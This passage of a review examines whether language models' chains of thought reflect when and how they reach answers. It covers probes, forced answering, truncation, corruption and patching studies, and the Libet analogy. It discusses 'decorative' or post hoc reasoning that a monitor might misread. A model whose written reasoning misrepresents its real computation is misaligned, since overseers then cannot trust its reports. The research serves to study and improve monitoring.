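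The direct test is to replace the silent 102 with 112 and see whether 107 becomes 117. Such interventions are hard to get right. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probes could read the carries in multi-digit sums from a model's hidden states. But when the experimenter copied in hidden states from a matched problem with the opposite carry, the model did not give the answer implied by the flipped carry in any of 64 test pairs. The model may not have used what the probes read, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong layers or positions, and the failure does not show which explanation is correct.

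A model can also calculate silently and in writing at the same time. Suppose 107 is readable from position 6, a lead of 14, but the model still works out 102 at position 11, writes it, and adds 5 to the written number at position 19. Both routes lead to 107, and timing cannot show which one the final answer depends on. Changing the written 102 to 112 would make the two routes give different answers. The model should then answer 117 if it relies on the text and 107 if it relies on its silent result. This test shows only which route determines the answer when the two conflict, and both may have contributed in the original run, where they agreed.

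### Accounts that come late but are accurate

*Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning*, a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, defines post hoc reasoning as reasoning produced "after a certain conclusion has already been guaranteed". Because such reasoning doesn't change the answer, they see no strong reason to believe it would be faithful.

A late account can be accurate, though nothing guarantees it. In case B, the same silent calculation produces both the text and the answer. A shopkeeper who adds up three prices at a glance can still explain the total correctly to a customer, even though the explanation had no influence on the total. This may be quite common on easy problems, since a model that has already computed 102 can simply write it down. If Claude Opus 4.5 had written out the steps of its silent calculation afterwards, the account would have been accurate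 despite being late.

Whether the text influences the answer is therefore a separate question from whether it describes the computation. Tests that cut or alter the text measure only influence, so they would give the same result for case B as for case C. In case B, a monitor learns the answer late but gets a correct account of how the model reached it.

An accurate account can also leave a lot out. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often confuse an incomplete chain with an unfaithful one. A transformer's computation runs through many components at once, so any summary in sentences has to omit most of it. They examined chains that one popular test had flagged as unfaithful for omitting a hint, and found that many were faithful by other measures, including more than half in some models. By the same reasoning, a chain that reports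 102 and 107 is not false just because it omits a rough estimate the model also made.

### A predictable answer need not be a decided one

Suppose a person starts out 70 percent inclined towards one answer to a yes-or-no question, then thinks it through with an open mind. If the 70 percent is accurate, then over many such questions they end up with the answer they first favoured 70 percent of the time. Anyone who could read the initial inclination would predict the final answer with 70 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing, even though the person had not yet decided anything and their thinking overturned the first inclination on three questions in ten.

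A probe that reads a model's hidden states before the chain begins, as in the work of Cox and colleagues, could succeed for the same reason. And 70 percent accuracy has other explanations. Imagine a model that has irrevocably settled its answer on 40 percent of the questions and has no inclination at all on the others. The probe would be right on all of the first group and half of the second:

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%

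The average can't show whether the model is still undecided on every question or has already decided on some, but the probe's confidence on individual questions might. In the first case, a good probe should be about 70 percent confident on every question, while in the second its confidence should cluster near 50 and 100 percent.

Even a highly accurate early probe does not show that the model has already decided on its answer. If the question is whether 17 × 6 + 5 is greater than 50, an honest reasoner starts out nearly certain, and a probe could be right 99 percent of the time, but the reasoner would still change the answer if it found a mistake. An early inclination is a decision only if the reasoner would keep to it when later steps pointed the other way, so an experimenter has to supply such steps and see whether the answer changes. Some early signals reflect only the token the model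 is about to emit, rather than an inclination toward an answer.

### Libet's clock

Neuroscientists have argued for four decades about a similar gap in people. In *Time of conscious intention to act* (1983), Benjamin Libet and colleagues had people make series of 40 simple movements, each whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot of light circle a clock face about every two and a half seconds, and after each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of voltage that precedes voluntary movements.

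For spontaneous movements, the readiness potential began about 550 ms before the movement, while people reported first feeling the wish to move about 200 ms before it. The brain activity therefore began about 350 ms before the reported intention. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act unconsciously, although he thought people could still veto it in the remaining time.

What exactly lagged is open to dispute. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 review, points out that the participants had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began. They did not yet know exactly when they would move, and only their awareness of that moment came late.

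*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) questions whether the start of the readiness potential marks a decision. Its model is a running total of brain activity. The total receives a small, steady input, leaks away in proportion to its size, and fluctuates at random. When it reaches a threshold, the person moves. The input brings the total near the threshold, and chance largely determines when it crosses.

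Experimenters then align the recordings to the moment of movement and average the signal leading up to it. Every recording in that average includes an upward fluctuation that reached the threshold. Similar fluctuations that fell back are missing, because no movement followed them. The average shows a smooth rise that looks like a plan under way. In this account, the brain commits to moving only when the signal crosses the threshold, about 150 ms before the button press. Schurger and colleagues' participants reported feeling the urge to move at nearly the same time, 152 ms before the press on average.

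Some evidence supports the model. Schurger and colleagues chose its settings to match how long people waited before moving, and the same settings then reproduced the shape of the readiness potential very closely. They also ran a version in which they interrupted the wait with an unpredictable click, and people had to press as soon as they heard it. In the fastest third of responses, the voltage had already drifted in the direction of the readiness potential before the click. People could not have been preparing for a click they didn't expect, so the drift probably reflected a fluctuation that was already close to the threshold.

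The authors accept that this shows only that the readiness potential could be noise. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain signals vary less from trial to trial as a self-initiated action approaches, which suggests that some consistent preparation also occurs. According to *Probing for intentions* (2025), researchers still disagree about what the potential reflects.

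### Looking back from the answer

The accumulator argument matters for language models because researchers also find commitment times by looking back from a known outcome. Suppose a tally starts at zero and randomly goes up or down by one at each token. The answer is "yes" if the tally ends above zero and "no" if it ends below. Nothing is planned, and a run of steps in the other direction could reverse the answer until late in the chain. Yet by a standard result about random walks, the tally stays on the winning side without a break for, on average, the last half of the chain. A researcher who applied the definition of commitment time would therefore report a long lead.

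When a real model's preference settles before its reasoning ends, the size of that lead therefore needs to be compared with what random drift alone would produce. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action, such as RIGHT or DOWN, a model preferred as it reasoned about its next move. The preference switched six times on average before it settled, and in the median case 50.6 percent of the reasoning came after that point. A tally that drifts at random would give about the same share.

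Other results in the paper suggest that its commitment times correspond to a real change in the reasoning. Explicit statements of the chosen direction occurred 29 times before commitment and 1,751 times after, too large a difference if the commitment times were unrelated to the reasoning. Descriptions of the surroundings also fell from 68 to 29 percent of sentences, but this is weaker evidence because reasoning tends to begin with description wherever one draws the line. The models also usually did not deliberate in the text over a choice they had already made, since only 37 percent of decisions settled before the text first mentioned an action as part of the decision.

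### Is there a moment of decision?

In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne raise a more basic objection to Libet. They argue that there is no exact moment at which a person becomes conscious of something. The brain registers the colour, position and motion of a spot in different places at different times, and goes on revising the results for hundreds of milliseconds. Dennett and Kinsbourne therefore reject the common picture of a single place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious, which they call the Cartesian Theater. If event A reaches one place before event B, and B reaches another place before A, neither place determines the order in which the person experiences them. A scientist can pick a point in this process as the moment of consciousness, but the choice is arbitrary.

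Libet's participants had to judge where the spot was when the wish arose. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that this judgment is a product of the brain's interpretation, and an artificial one that the task creates. In their view, it doesn't reveal when an intention arrived in consciousness, because there was no such arrival. They also warn that probing the stream of processing early can disturb it.

Much of this does not apply to timing studies of models. Researchers don't have to ask a model when it felt something, and a chain of thought can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not the model is conscious. The brain's slow signals blur the order of events over large distances, but Dennett and Kinsbourne say this blur would be negligible at the speed of a computer. In a transformer, researchers know exactly which layer and token came first. They can also read a hidden state without changing the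 run. Forcing an answer changes only a copy of the run, so the original can continue undisturbed.

Token selection is also a definite endpoint, because a selected token stays in the text and everything the model writes later can depend on it. In models that write from left to right, the order of the text therefore matches the order of writing. Masked diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) describes how such a model can fix the answer at the end of a response before it has written the reasoning printed above. All three models tested filled a single-token slot reserved for the answer very early. Delaying that slot improved accuracy more than an equivalent delay to a reasoning token did, so answering early reduced accuracy.

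In an ordinary model, the objection to a single moment of decision applies to the answer before the model writes it. If a probe, forced answering and the logit lens give different times for 107, none of these is the true moment at which the model decided. Two measures could even disagree about whether 102 or 107 came first. Timing can still be useful, because a researcher can ask which of these states the later ones depend on.

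### The finite-answer theory

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* accepts that a commitment time is relative to a measure, and tries to define one measure exactly. It considers tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". At each point in the chain, the researchers calculate how probable the model would find each answer if it came next. For an answer of several tokens, they add up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it. The difference between the two totals is the model's preference:

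δ = log P("yes" | text so far) − log P("no" | text so far)

A δ of 0 means the two answers are equally probable, and a δ of 2 means "yes" has about 88 percent of their combined probability. The commitment time is the first position where the answer the model will eventually write is the more probable one, δ has an absolute value of at least 2, and that answer stays more probable until the text states it.

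The researchers measure probabilities instead of letting the model continue from each point and recording its answer. When the software always picks the top-scoring token, the model writes the same continuation again, so its answer would look settled from the first token on any problem.

The experiment tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 352 problems with a fixed five-line format. In most problems, the model had to determine whether the sum of four numbers is even, writing two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict. In the rest, it had to determine whether one pair of numbers has a larger sum than another. The table gives averages in tokens, including those from a rerun with stricter control of the format.

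| Task | Verdict written at | Lead | Lead in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, different answer words | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The leads are all positive, but those for the even-or-odd problems are weak evidence of an early decision, because the total and the word "even" both come before the verdict and either one reveals the answer. The median lead in the first run was only 9 or 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the total to the verdict. The rerun's leads are shorter still, about the distance from "even" to the verdict. A model that did all its reasoning in the visible text would produce leads like these. The first run's leads also cover only 37 to 42 percent of the text before the verdict, less than the half expected from a random tally.

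On the comparison problems, by contrast, the lead covered 85 percent of the text, so the model's preference had usually settled before it finished the first sum. The researchers also tried predicting the answer without hindsight, by stopping as soon as δ was large enough and had kept the same sign for three tokens. This rule stopped almost immediately on every task. It predicted the eventual answer 95 percent of the time on comparisons but only 51 to 52 percent of the time on even-or-odd problems, which is no better than guessing. A model can often tell immediately which pair of numbers is larger, so it may well start with a strong and justified preference. But the lead fell from 31 to 14 tokens in the rerun, so its length depends heavily on the format.

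A model can also count as committed to a wrong answer, because the definition refers to whatever answer it eventually writes. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong. In eight of those, its preference settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before the verdict, compared with 33 for correct answers. Its preference also switched more often for wrong answers, an average of 5.5 times compared with 0.7 for correct ones.

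This is a strength of the definition, because when a model miscalculates and answers 117, a researcher still needs to know whether the error arose in the written steps or before them.

The definition also has drawbacks. It depends on the exact wording of the candidate answers. When the researchers scored a bare "yes" or "no" instead of the full verdict line, the preferred answer changed at up to 11 percent of the positions they checked, depending on the task. For numerical answers such as 107, someone would first have to list the candidates. The preference also may not be what produces the verdict. The researchers tried to move δ towards the other answer by steering the hidden states, but their strongest intervention shifted it by only 0.12 on average, when the typical distance to the point where the preference switches was 2.58, and none of the model's written answers changed.

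## Stopping or altering the written reasoning

Some tests of faithfulness use only a model's text and answers. The experimenter cuts a chain of thought short, or changes something in it, and asks the model for an answer. If the answer matches the one the model gave after the full, original chain, the missing or altered text may not have mattered. These tests require a model that will continue from text the experimenter supplies.

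### Four tests from 2023

*Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* proposed four such tests: cutting the chain short, adding a mistake to it, rewording it, and replacing it with dots. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

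For the truncation test, they cut each chain after every sentence and recorded how often the model still gave its original answer. They plotted this rate against the share of the chain the model had seen, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means cutting the chain never changed the answer. To add a mistake, they had a language model rewrite one sentence to include an error, then let the original model continue the chain from there.

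| Questions | Area, truncation | Area, added mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer without its chain of thought. On the algebra problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. On the logic questions, the chain often changed the answer, but accuracy hardly changed. It must have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, so a chain can influence answers without making them more accurate overall.

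The test with added mistakes is harder to interpret than truncation because the model continues writing after the error and can correct it. An unchanged answer could therefore mean either that the answer doesn't depend on the chain or that the model used the chain and corrected the error.

Replacing the chain with dots did not improve accuracy over having no chain, and reworded chains worked about as well as the originals. Where the chain helped, the model therefore seems to have used its meaning. Larger models relied less on their chains on most tasks. Lanham and colleagues describe the larger models' reasoning as less faithful for that reason, although a chain that does not influence the answer can still be accurate.

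Researchers still use all four tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applied them across languages and concluded that faithfulness is higher in lower-resource languages. That would fit the 2023 results if models rely more on the written reasoning when tasks are harder for them.

### The commitment boundary

Modern reasoning traces can run to hundreds of sentences, so researchers can look for the point where the answer settles. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with three open-weight models on four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science. They split each trace into sentences and built prefixes containing no sentences, the first sentence, the first two, and so on. After each prefix they added the marker that ends the model's reasoning and a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They then recorded the model's answer and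 measured its confidence by the probability of the answer's first token.

The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence the most. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, then:

boundary = the sentence i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Here is an invented example for 17 × 6 + 5.

| Latest sentence the model has seen | Confidence in 107 | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | |
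| "I'll multiply first." | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| "17 times 6 is 102." | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| "Adding 5 gives 107." | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| "Wait, let me check that." | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| "Yes, 102 plus 5 is 107." | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The boundary is the sentence "Adding 5 gives 107", and the model writes two more sentences after it.

The researchers excluded traces where the model could solve the problem without reasoning or where the full chain raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This limits the analysis to problems where the chain helped. The results therefore can't show how often a model has its answer before the chain begins, because the exclusions remove most such cases. The researchers also discarded some traces where the first token didn't clearly identify the answer. If the model splits numbers into digits and the final answer is 49, a high probability for "4" might reflect a different answer, such as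 420.

Every trace has a largest rise, and therefore a boundary, so the interesting result is how sharp the boundary was. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on the MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In all the retained traces, confidence after the boundary also stayed above the midpoint between its values with no chain and with the full chain.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. On average it came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens in gemma-4-26B, depending on the problem set, and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b. Openings such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so readers can't use them to tell whether the answer is still undecided.

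Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. They raised or lowered each one by at most five.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer survives damage before the boundary | Answer survives damage after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the text after the boundary is "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer but has little or no effect on it.

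### Is the answer already on the page?

In the invented example, the boundary falls on the sentence that states 107. The model's answer stops changing with two sentences of reasoning left, but the model has just written that answer down, so there is no gap between when the answer forms and when it appears. A gap would require the boundary to come at least one sentence before the text first states the answer.

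Scalena and colleagues measure how far the boundary lies from the end of the chain, which doesn't distinguish these two situations. A model that solves a problem quickly, states the answer and then spends four fifths of its trace checking it would have a boundary as early as gemma's. A sharp rise in confidence would also be expected if the decisive sentence usually contained the answer. An easy check would be to compare the boundary's position with that of the first sentence that states the final answer. Without that comparison, the 13 to 23 percent is evidence that a lot of writing follows the point where the answer settles, but not that the answer settles long before it is stated.

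The study's "mid-guesses", confident forced answers that differ from the final one, raise a similar problem. The researchers interpret them as hypotheses the model considers and later drops, but a model that has just written "17 times 6 is 102" might answer 102 when forced simply because it is the latest result. Separate traces of the same problem shared most of their mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71, but intermediate results would also recur across traces.

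The corruption test also compares unequal conditions. When the damage came before the boundary, the model saw only the damaged prefix. When it came after, the model saw the whole chain, including an intact prefix that was enough to reproduce the answer in every trace. A high survival rate is unsurprising in the second case, because the model could rely on the intact prefix even if it read the later text closely. A better comparison would damage the early numbers and leave the later sentences in place. If the answer then survived, the later text would have helped to restore it. The later text can clearly affect the answer, since 28 percent of answers changed when the experimenters altered half the later numbers, despite the intact prefix.

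In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the first written answer into account, but they needed hidden states to do so. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text and whether the logit lens gave it a probability above 0.3. The two checks agreed on 61.9 percent of steps across nine models and seven benchmarks. The checks can disagree in either direction, since the text may contain the answer when the lens does not show it. Lower agreement tended to accompany longer internal leads, but the correlation was moderate (−0.48).

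The agreement score also varies in ways that timing alone doesn't easily explain. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, it was 90 percent for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but 19 percent for the 14-billion version. The lens may be picking up differences in how the models format their answers. Replacing the text at steps where the lens reading had stopped changing gave a more convincing result. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so much of that text was probably unnecessary for the final answer.

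### Writing after the last change of answer

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used forced answering after each sentence to find the last point where a model's answer changed. Unlike Scalena and colleagues, they kept the problems the model could solve without reasoning. They ignored changes that lasted only a few sentences. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 percent of queries. In those queries, the model wrote an average of about 760 tokens after the last change.

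Those averages combine four very different tasks.

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 867 | 43% |
| Numerical answer | 23.5% | 1,193 | 52% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 | 45% |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 | 57% |

Choosing a tool seems to need hardly any reasoning, and including that task lowers the overall share of examples in which the answer changed. The task's figure of 856 tokens apparently comes from about a dozen of the 1,000 examples, because the answer never changed in the others. On numerical problems, which are most like 17 × 6 + 5, the answer changed more than three quarters of the time. The figure of 760 tokens also depends on ignoring short-lived changes. If every change is counted, the average over the four tasks is about 550 tokens.

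The paper's title overstates these results. An answer that never changes may only have been a good first guess. When answers did change, the last change came roughly halfway through, which is also where it would fall on average if the answer followed a randomly drifting tally. On harder benchmarks, between 32 and 67 percent of the tokens came after the last change. The study provides better evidence of wasted tokens. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to detect when reasoning could stop, which saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than two percent.

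Other studies find that models commit to an answer later. In multi-digit addition, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that forced answers could be right early but became stable only near the end of the trace. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scored the answer options at each quarter of the chain for multiple-choice image questions that a model answered incorrectly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint in 33.8 percent of these errors. In the rest, the option it eventually chose was not yet securely in the lead.

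### Steps that matter and steps that don't

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) score each step of a chain separately, rather than using a single boundary to separate the steps that matter from the rest. They make small changes to the numbers in a step, force the model to answer immediately afterwards, and measure how much its confidence in its original final answer changes.

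Changing one step at a time can be misleading, as Zhao and colleagues explain in a plainer account of the work. Suppose a model writes "17 times 6 is 102. Adding 5 gives 107" and then checks the calculation with "17 times 6 plus 5 is 107". Altering only the check may change nothing, because the earlier sentences still lead to 107. But if those sentences contained an error, the check could rescue the answer. The researchers therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in them altered:

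score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If altering the check lowers confidence in 107 from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.70 to 0.10 when they are damaged, the check's score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305. A test that altered only the check would give 0.01, which would make the check look useless.

The researchers call steps with scores near zero "decorative." On MATH problems, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 percent of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. Some of these low-scoring steps were checks of earlier work. In one small model's traces on AIME problems, only 6.4 percent of steps scored above 0.3. Decorative steps were mixed in with influential ones, and later steps scored higher on average.

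This is compatible with Scalena and colleagues' finding of little influence late in the chain, because the two studies force the answer at different points. Scalena and colleagues altered the later sentences while leaving a sufficient early part intact. Zhao and colleagues forced an answer directly after the altered step, and half of each score came from runs with damaged earlier steps. Late steps often contain the answer or something close to it, so altering them can have a large effect.

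The same design can make an early step look decorative when it isn't. Early in a long problem, the model may be unable to give the final answer whether or not the step is correct. Its confidence in that answer is then close to zero in both cases, so the step's score is also close to zero, even if everything later depends on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and may miss some causal routes. They also show that removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserves accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowers it. This supports using the score to shorten finished chains, but it is weaker evidence about how the model wrote them, because a shortened chain can still contain results that came from the deleted steps.

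### When the model copies the last line

Many chains end with a sentence like "The answer is 107". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows that this sentence can badly distort corruption tests by making the calculations near the end seem more important than they are. The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems whose worked solutions usually end this way. When Qwen 2.5-3B read an intact solution, it gave the right answer 97 percent of the time. Corrupting the first or middle third made no difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21 percent. When Garcia removed the answer sentence and kept the calculations, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only four points, from 96 to 92 percent.

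Garcia then gave models correct calculations followed by a wrong final answer.

| Model | Accuracy with a correct last line | Accuracy with a wrong last line | Copied the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The effect almost disappears in the largest model, but part of the decline comes from the wording, because the two smaller models were given a more forceful wrong ending. With the ordinary ending, the 7-billion-parameter model copied the wrong answer 59 percent of the time. It copied the wrong answer only 2 percent of the time when that answer came before the question.

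These models could often answer correctly without the last line. In a related test with the answer line removed, Qwen 2.5-3B still got 58 percent of problems right, compared with 6 percent from the question alone. The models also appear to have used reasoning they wrote themselves. On 200 problems, Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own chain and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 1.5 percent before any reasoning, 2 percent after one step, 14 percent after two, 27 percent after three and 56 percent at the end. The answers therefore became available gradually, although a corruption test on finished solutions would have suggested that only the last line mattered.

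Corruption tests measure how a model reads a finished chain, which is a different task from writing one. As controls, Garcia recommends checking that the model does much better with the chain than with the question alone, recording where the chain states its final answer, and corrupting the beginning, middle and end separately.

The same problem may affect experiments that give one model's chain to another. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, three versions of Olmo-3, an open model, were all more accurate when they read chains from the fully trained version than when they read chains from earlier stages of training. The fully trained version's chains may contain better reasoning, but they may also just state the right answer more often. In that case, a model that copied the answer would benefit as much as one that followed the steps.

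### How forced answering can mislead

Truncation avoids putting false numbers in the text, but it creates an unusual input, because models rarely receive reasoning that stops halfway through a calculation, followed by a request for the answer. A model might therefore respond badly even when it is close to the answer. Lanham and colleagues suspected a similar effect when accuracy fell slightly on some tasks after they replaced chains of thought with long rows of dots.

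The cue can also produce an answer too early, when the model would otherwise have continued comparing two possibilities. Scalena and colleagues call the cue a "soft intervention" for this reason, and limit their conclusions to the answer a model would give if forced. They also compare only the model's top answer at each point, so a sentence that lowers that answer's probability from 90 to 60 percent would leave the recorded answer unchanged.

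Extra computation during the cue is a more serious problem for timing. Suppose the experimenter cuts the running example after "17 times 6 is 102" and adds "Therefore, the final answer is". The model can add 5 while it processes those words and then answer 107. In the uncut run, it might have done the addition only after writing "Adding 5 gives". The experimenter would then infer from the forced answer that the model computed 107 a sentence earlier than it did in the uncut run.

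This error should grow as models get better at silent calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 can solve a problem with three operations at the last token of the prompt, so it would pass a forced-answer test on 17 × 6 + 5 before writing anything, even if it normally relied on its written steps. The same difficulty affects the 2023 finding that larger models have less faithful chains of thought, because truncation can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that uses it but could manage without it.

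Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping forced answers short, as the addition study did with its limit of 16 tokens (Scalena and colleagues allowed 64). Researchers could also vary the length of the cue. If a longer cue moved the commitment time earlier, the model would probably be doing some of the work while reading it. Probes don't need a cue, and *Reasoning Theater* compares them with forced answering in DeepSeek-R1.

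## Arithmetic problems with known intermediate values

Formation times and writing times are easiest to compare when the researcher knows in advance every intermediate value and which token will state it. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) built such problems from single-digit sums and differences, such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The model needs to find that B is 5 before it can find that A is 6, so B corresponds to 102 in the running example and A to 107. Of the published studies, this one seems to come closest to a direct timing test of a chain of thought.

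### Five levels of problem

Each prompt starts with three solved examples that set the format of the chain. For the problem above, the model should copy out both equations, state that "B=5", repeat the equation for A, substitute 5 for B to get "A=1+5", and finish with "A=6". The nine models tested had between 3 and 34 billion parameters, and nearly all of them did this without mistakes. The exception was the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, which solved only 38 percent of the hardest problems.

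The letters, digits and signs vary, but all the problems at one level have the same layout and need the same calculations in the same order. Kudo and colleagues could therefore train a separate linear probe for every combination of token, layer and variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. No addition or subtraction in the test problems appeared in the training problems, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 2+3 equals 5.

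They define the time at which the model has a value v as follows:

t*(v) = the first token at which the best layer's probe reads v with more than 90 percent accuracy

t* is the formation time described earlier, measured with a probe. The probe's accuracy is an average over 2,000 problems, so t* can't show whether B forms early on some problems and late on others. Each position has its own probe, so the results also don't show whether a value keeps the same format from token to token, which temporal generalization would test.

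The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Before the chain" means the best accuracy at any layer and any token of the problem.

| Level | Problem | Before the chain | Within the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=1+B, B=2; A=? | A 35.8%, B 100% | A 100%, B 100% |
| 2 | A=2+3, B=1+A; B=? | A 49.2%, B 21.6% | A 100%, B 94.7% |
| 3 | A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | A 17.9%, B 50.5% | A 97.4%, B 100% |
| 4 | A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=? | A 17.2%, B 47.7%, C 43.7% | A 100%, B 100%, C 23.7% |
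| 5 | A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | A 18.1%, B 22.6%, C 50.6% | A 100%, B 100%, C 100% |

Before the chain of thought begins, the probes decode a number perfectly if the problem states it, about a third to a half of the time if it takes one calculation, and about a fifth if it takes more. Probe accuracy doesn't pass 90 percent for any calculated value until the chain has begun. Level 4 includes an unnecessary equation for C, and accuracy for C never passes 90 percent.

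### The timing of B and A

In the Level 3 problem, the probe for B first passes 90 percent at token 16 of the chain, and the 5 in "B=5" is token 17 by the paper's numbering. This lead of about one token is the ordinary minimum. The probe for A passes 90 percent at token 36, four tokens after the model writes the 5 in "A=1+5" and shortly before it writes the 6. Both values become readable inside the equation that states them, as one would expect if the model works out each number just before writing it.

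The probes found no sign of A before the chain. Their accuracy was exactly 17.8 percent for five of the nine models, which suggests that those probes had found nothing and always predicted the most common answer. For B, accuracy before the chain ranged from 28.9 percent in Mistral-Nemo to 67.4 percent in Qwen2.5-32B, and was well above guessing for most models. The hidden states therefore contain something related to B before the model writes a word, though the probes can't read it reliably.

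Kudo and colleagues also looked at errors by Llama 3.2-3B. In one case B was 4, but the model wrote 0. When the model made such mistakes, the probe had often found the correct value at an earlier token. This is a small observation, reported without a rate, but timing studies should look for such cases because the model may have had the correct value and still written a wrong one.

### Is the model preparing B?

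Kudo and colleagues take the low accuracy for C in Level 4 as a sign that models don't derive values they don't need. The figures from before the chain give this little support. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's accuracy was 43.7 percent for the unneeded C and 47.7 percent for the needed B. In Qwen2.5-32B, it was slightly higher for C, at 64.4 percent against 62.8 percent. The gap opens only within the chain, where the model writes out B and never mentions C. So before the chain, models seem to treat the two equations much alike. Either they do some computation on every equation they read, or the probes are picking up traces of the equation's digits.

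The format of the chain also matters. In an extra experiment, the worked examples showed a shorter chain, "B=5, A=6", and Qwen2.5-7B still got 99.5 percent of problems right. But the accuracy before the chain rose from 50.5 to 69.7 percent for B and from 17.9 to 34.8 percent for A. The model may do more of the computation in advance when the examples call for a shorter chain.

When the examples showed no steps, just "A=6", the model was right 77.8 percent of the time, and no probe passed 90 percent for either value. Kudo and colleagues suggest that when the model fails on a problem, the values may not be readable either. But the same model that appears to have no answer before its chain can usually produce the answer without one, so it mostly writes the full chain on these problems because the examples lead it to, rather than because it needs the steps.

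### Patching the chain

To find out which hidden states the model uses, Kudo and colleagues patched Qwen2.5-7B on Level 3 problems. They divided the hidden states into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers, and replaced one block at a time with the corresponding block from another problem. For example, they could run the model on "A=1+B, B=2+4", where the answer is 7, and copy in a block from "A=2+B, B=1+3", where the answer is 6. The patch succeeded if the model then wrote the value from the other problem.

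Kudo and colleagues measured this for three tokens: the 5 in "B=5", the 5 in "A=1+5" and the final 6. Outside the target's own block, patches succeeded only at the last place that contained the information needed to produce the target. The 5 in "B=5" depended on the restated equation "B=2+3" just before it, and the 5 in "A=1+5" depended on "B=5". Patching the original problem did not change the final answer. They call this pattern a recency bias.

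"A=1+5" depends on "B=5", which also suggests that the model does not add 2 and 3 again. If it did, patching "B=2+3" should have changed the result. The model seems to copy the 5 it has already written, using the chain as a memory.

These results are good evidence that the written steps influence the answer, but the design favours that outcome. The experimenters kept the rest of the chain fixed and let the model choose only the target token. When the model reached the final answer, the text already contained "A=1+5" with the original digits, and any competent model would answer 6 from that line. A model that had computed 6 silently and then also followed its own text would probably produce the same result.

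Kudo and colleagues call a chain faithful if the answer depends on it, so their experiments are more about whether the chain is post hoc than whether it is accurate. They state that they don't study whether the chain itself depends on the model's state before it begins.

### What changed after the first version

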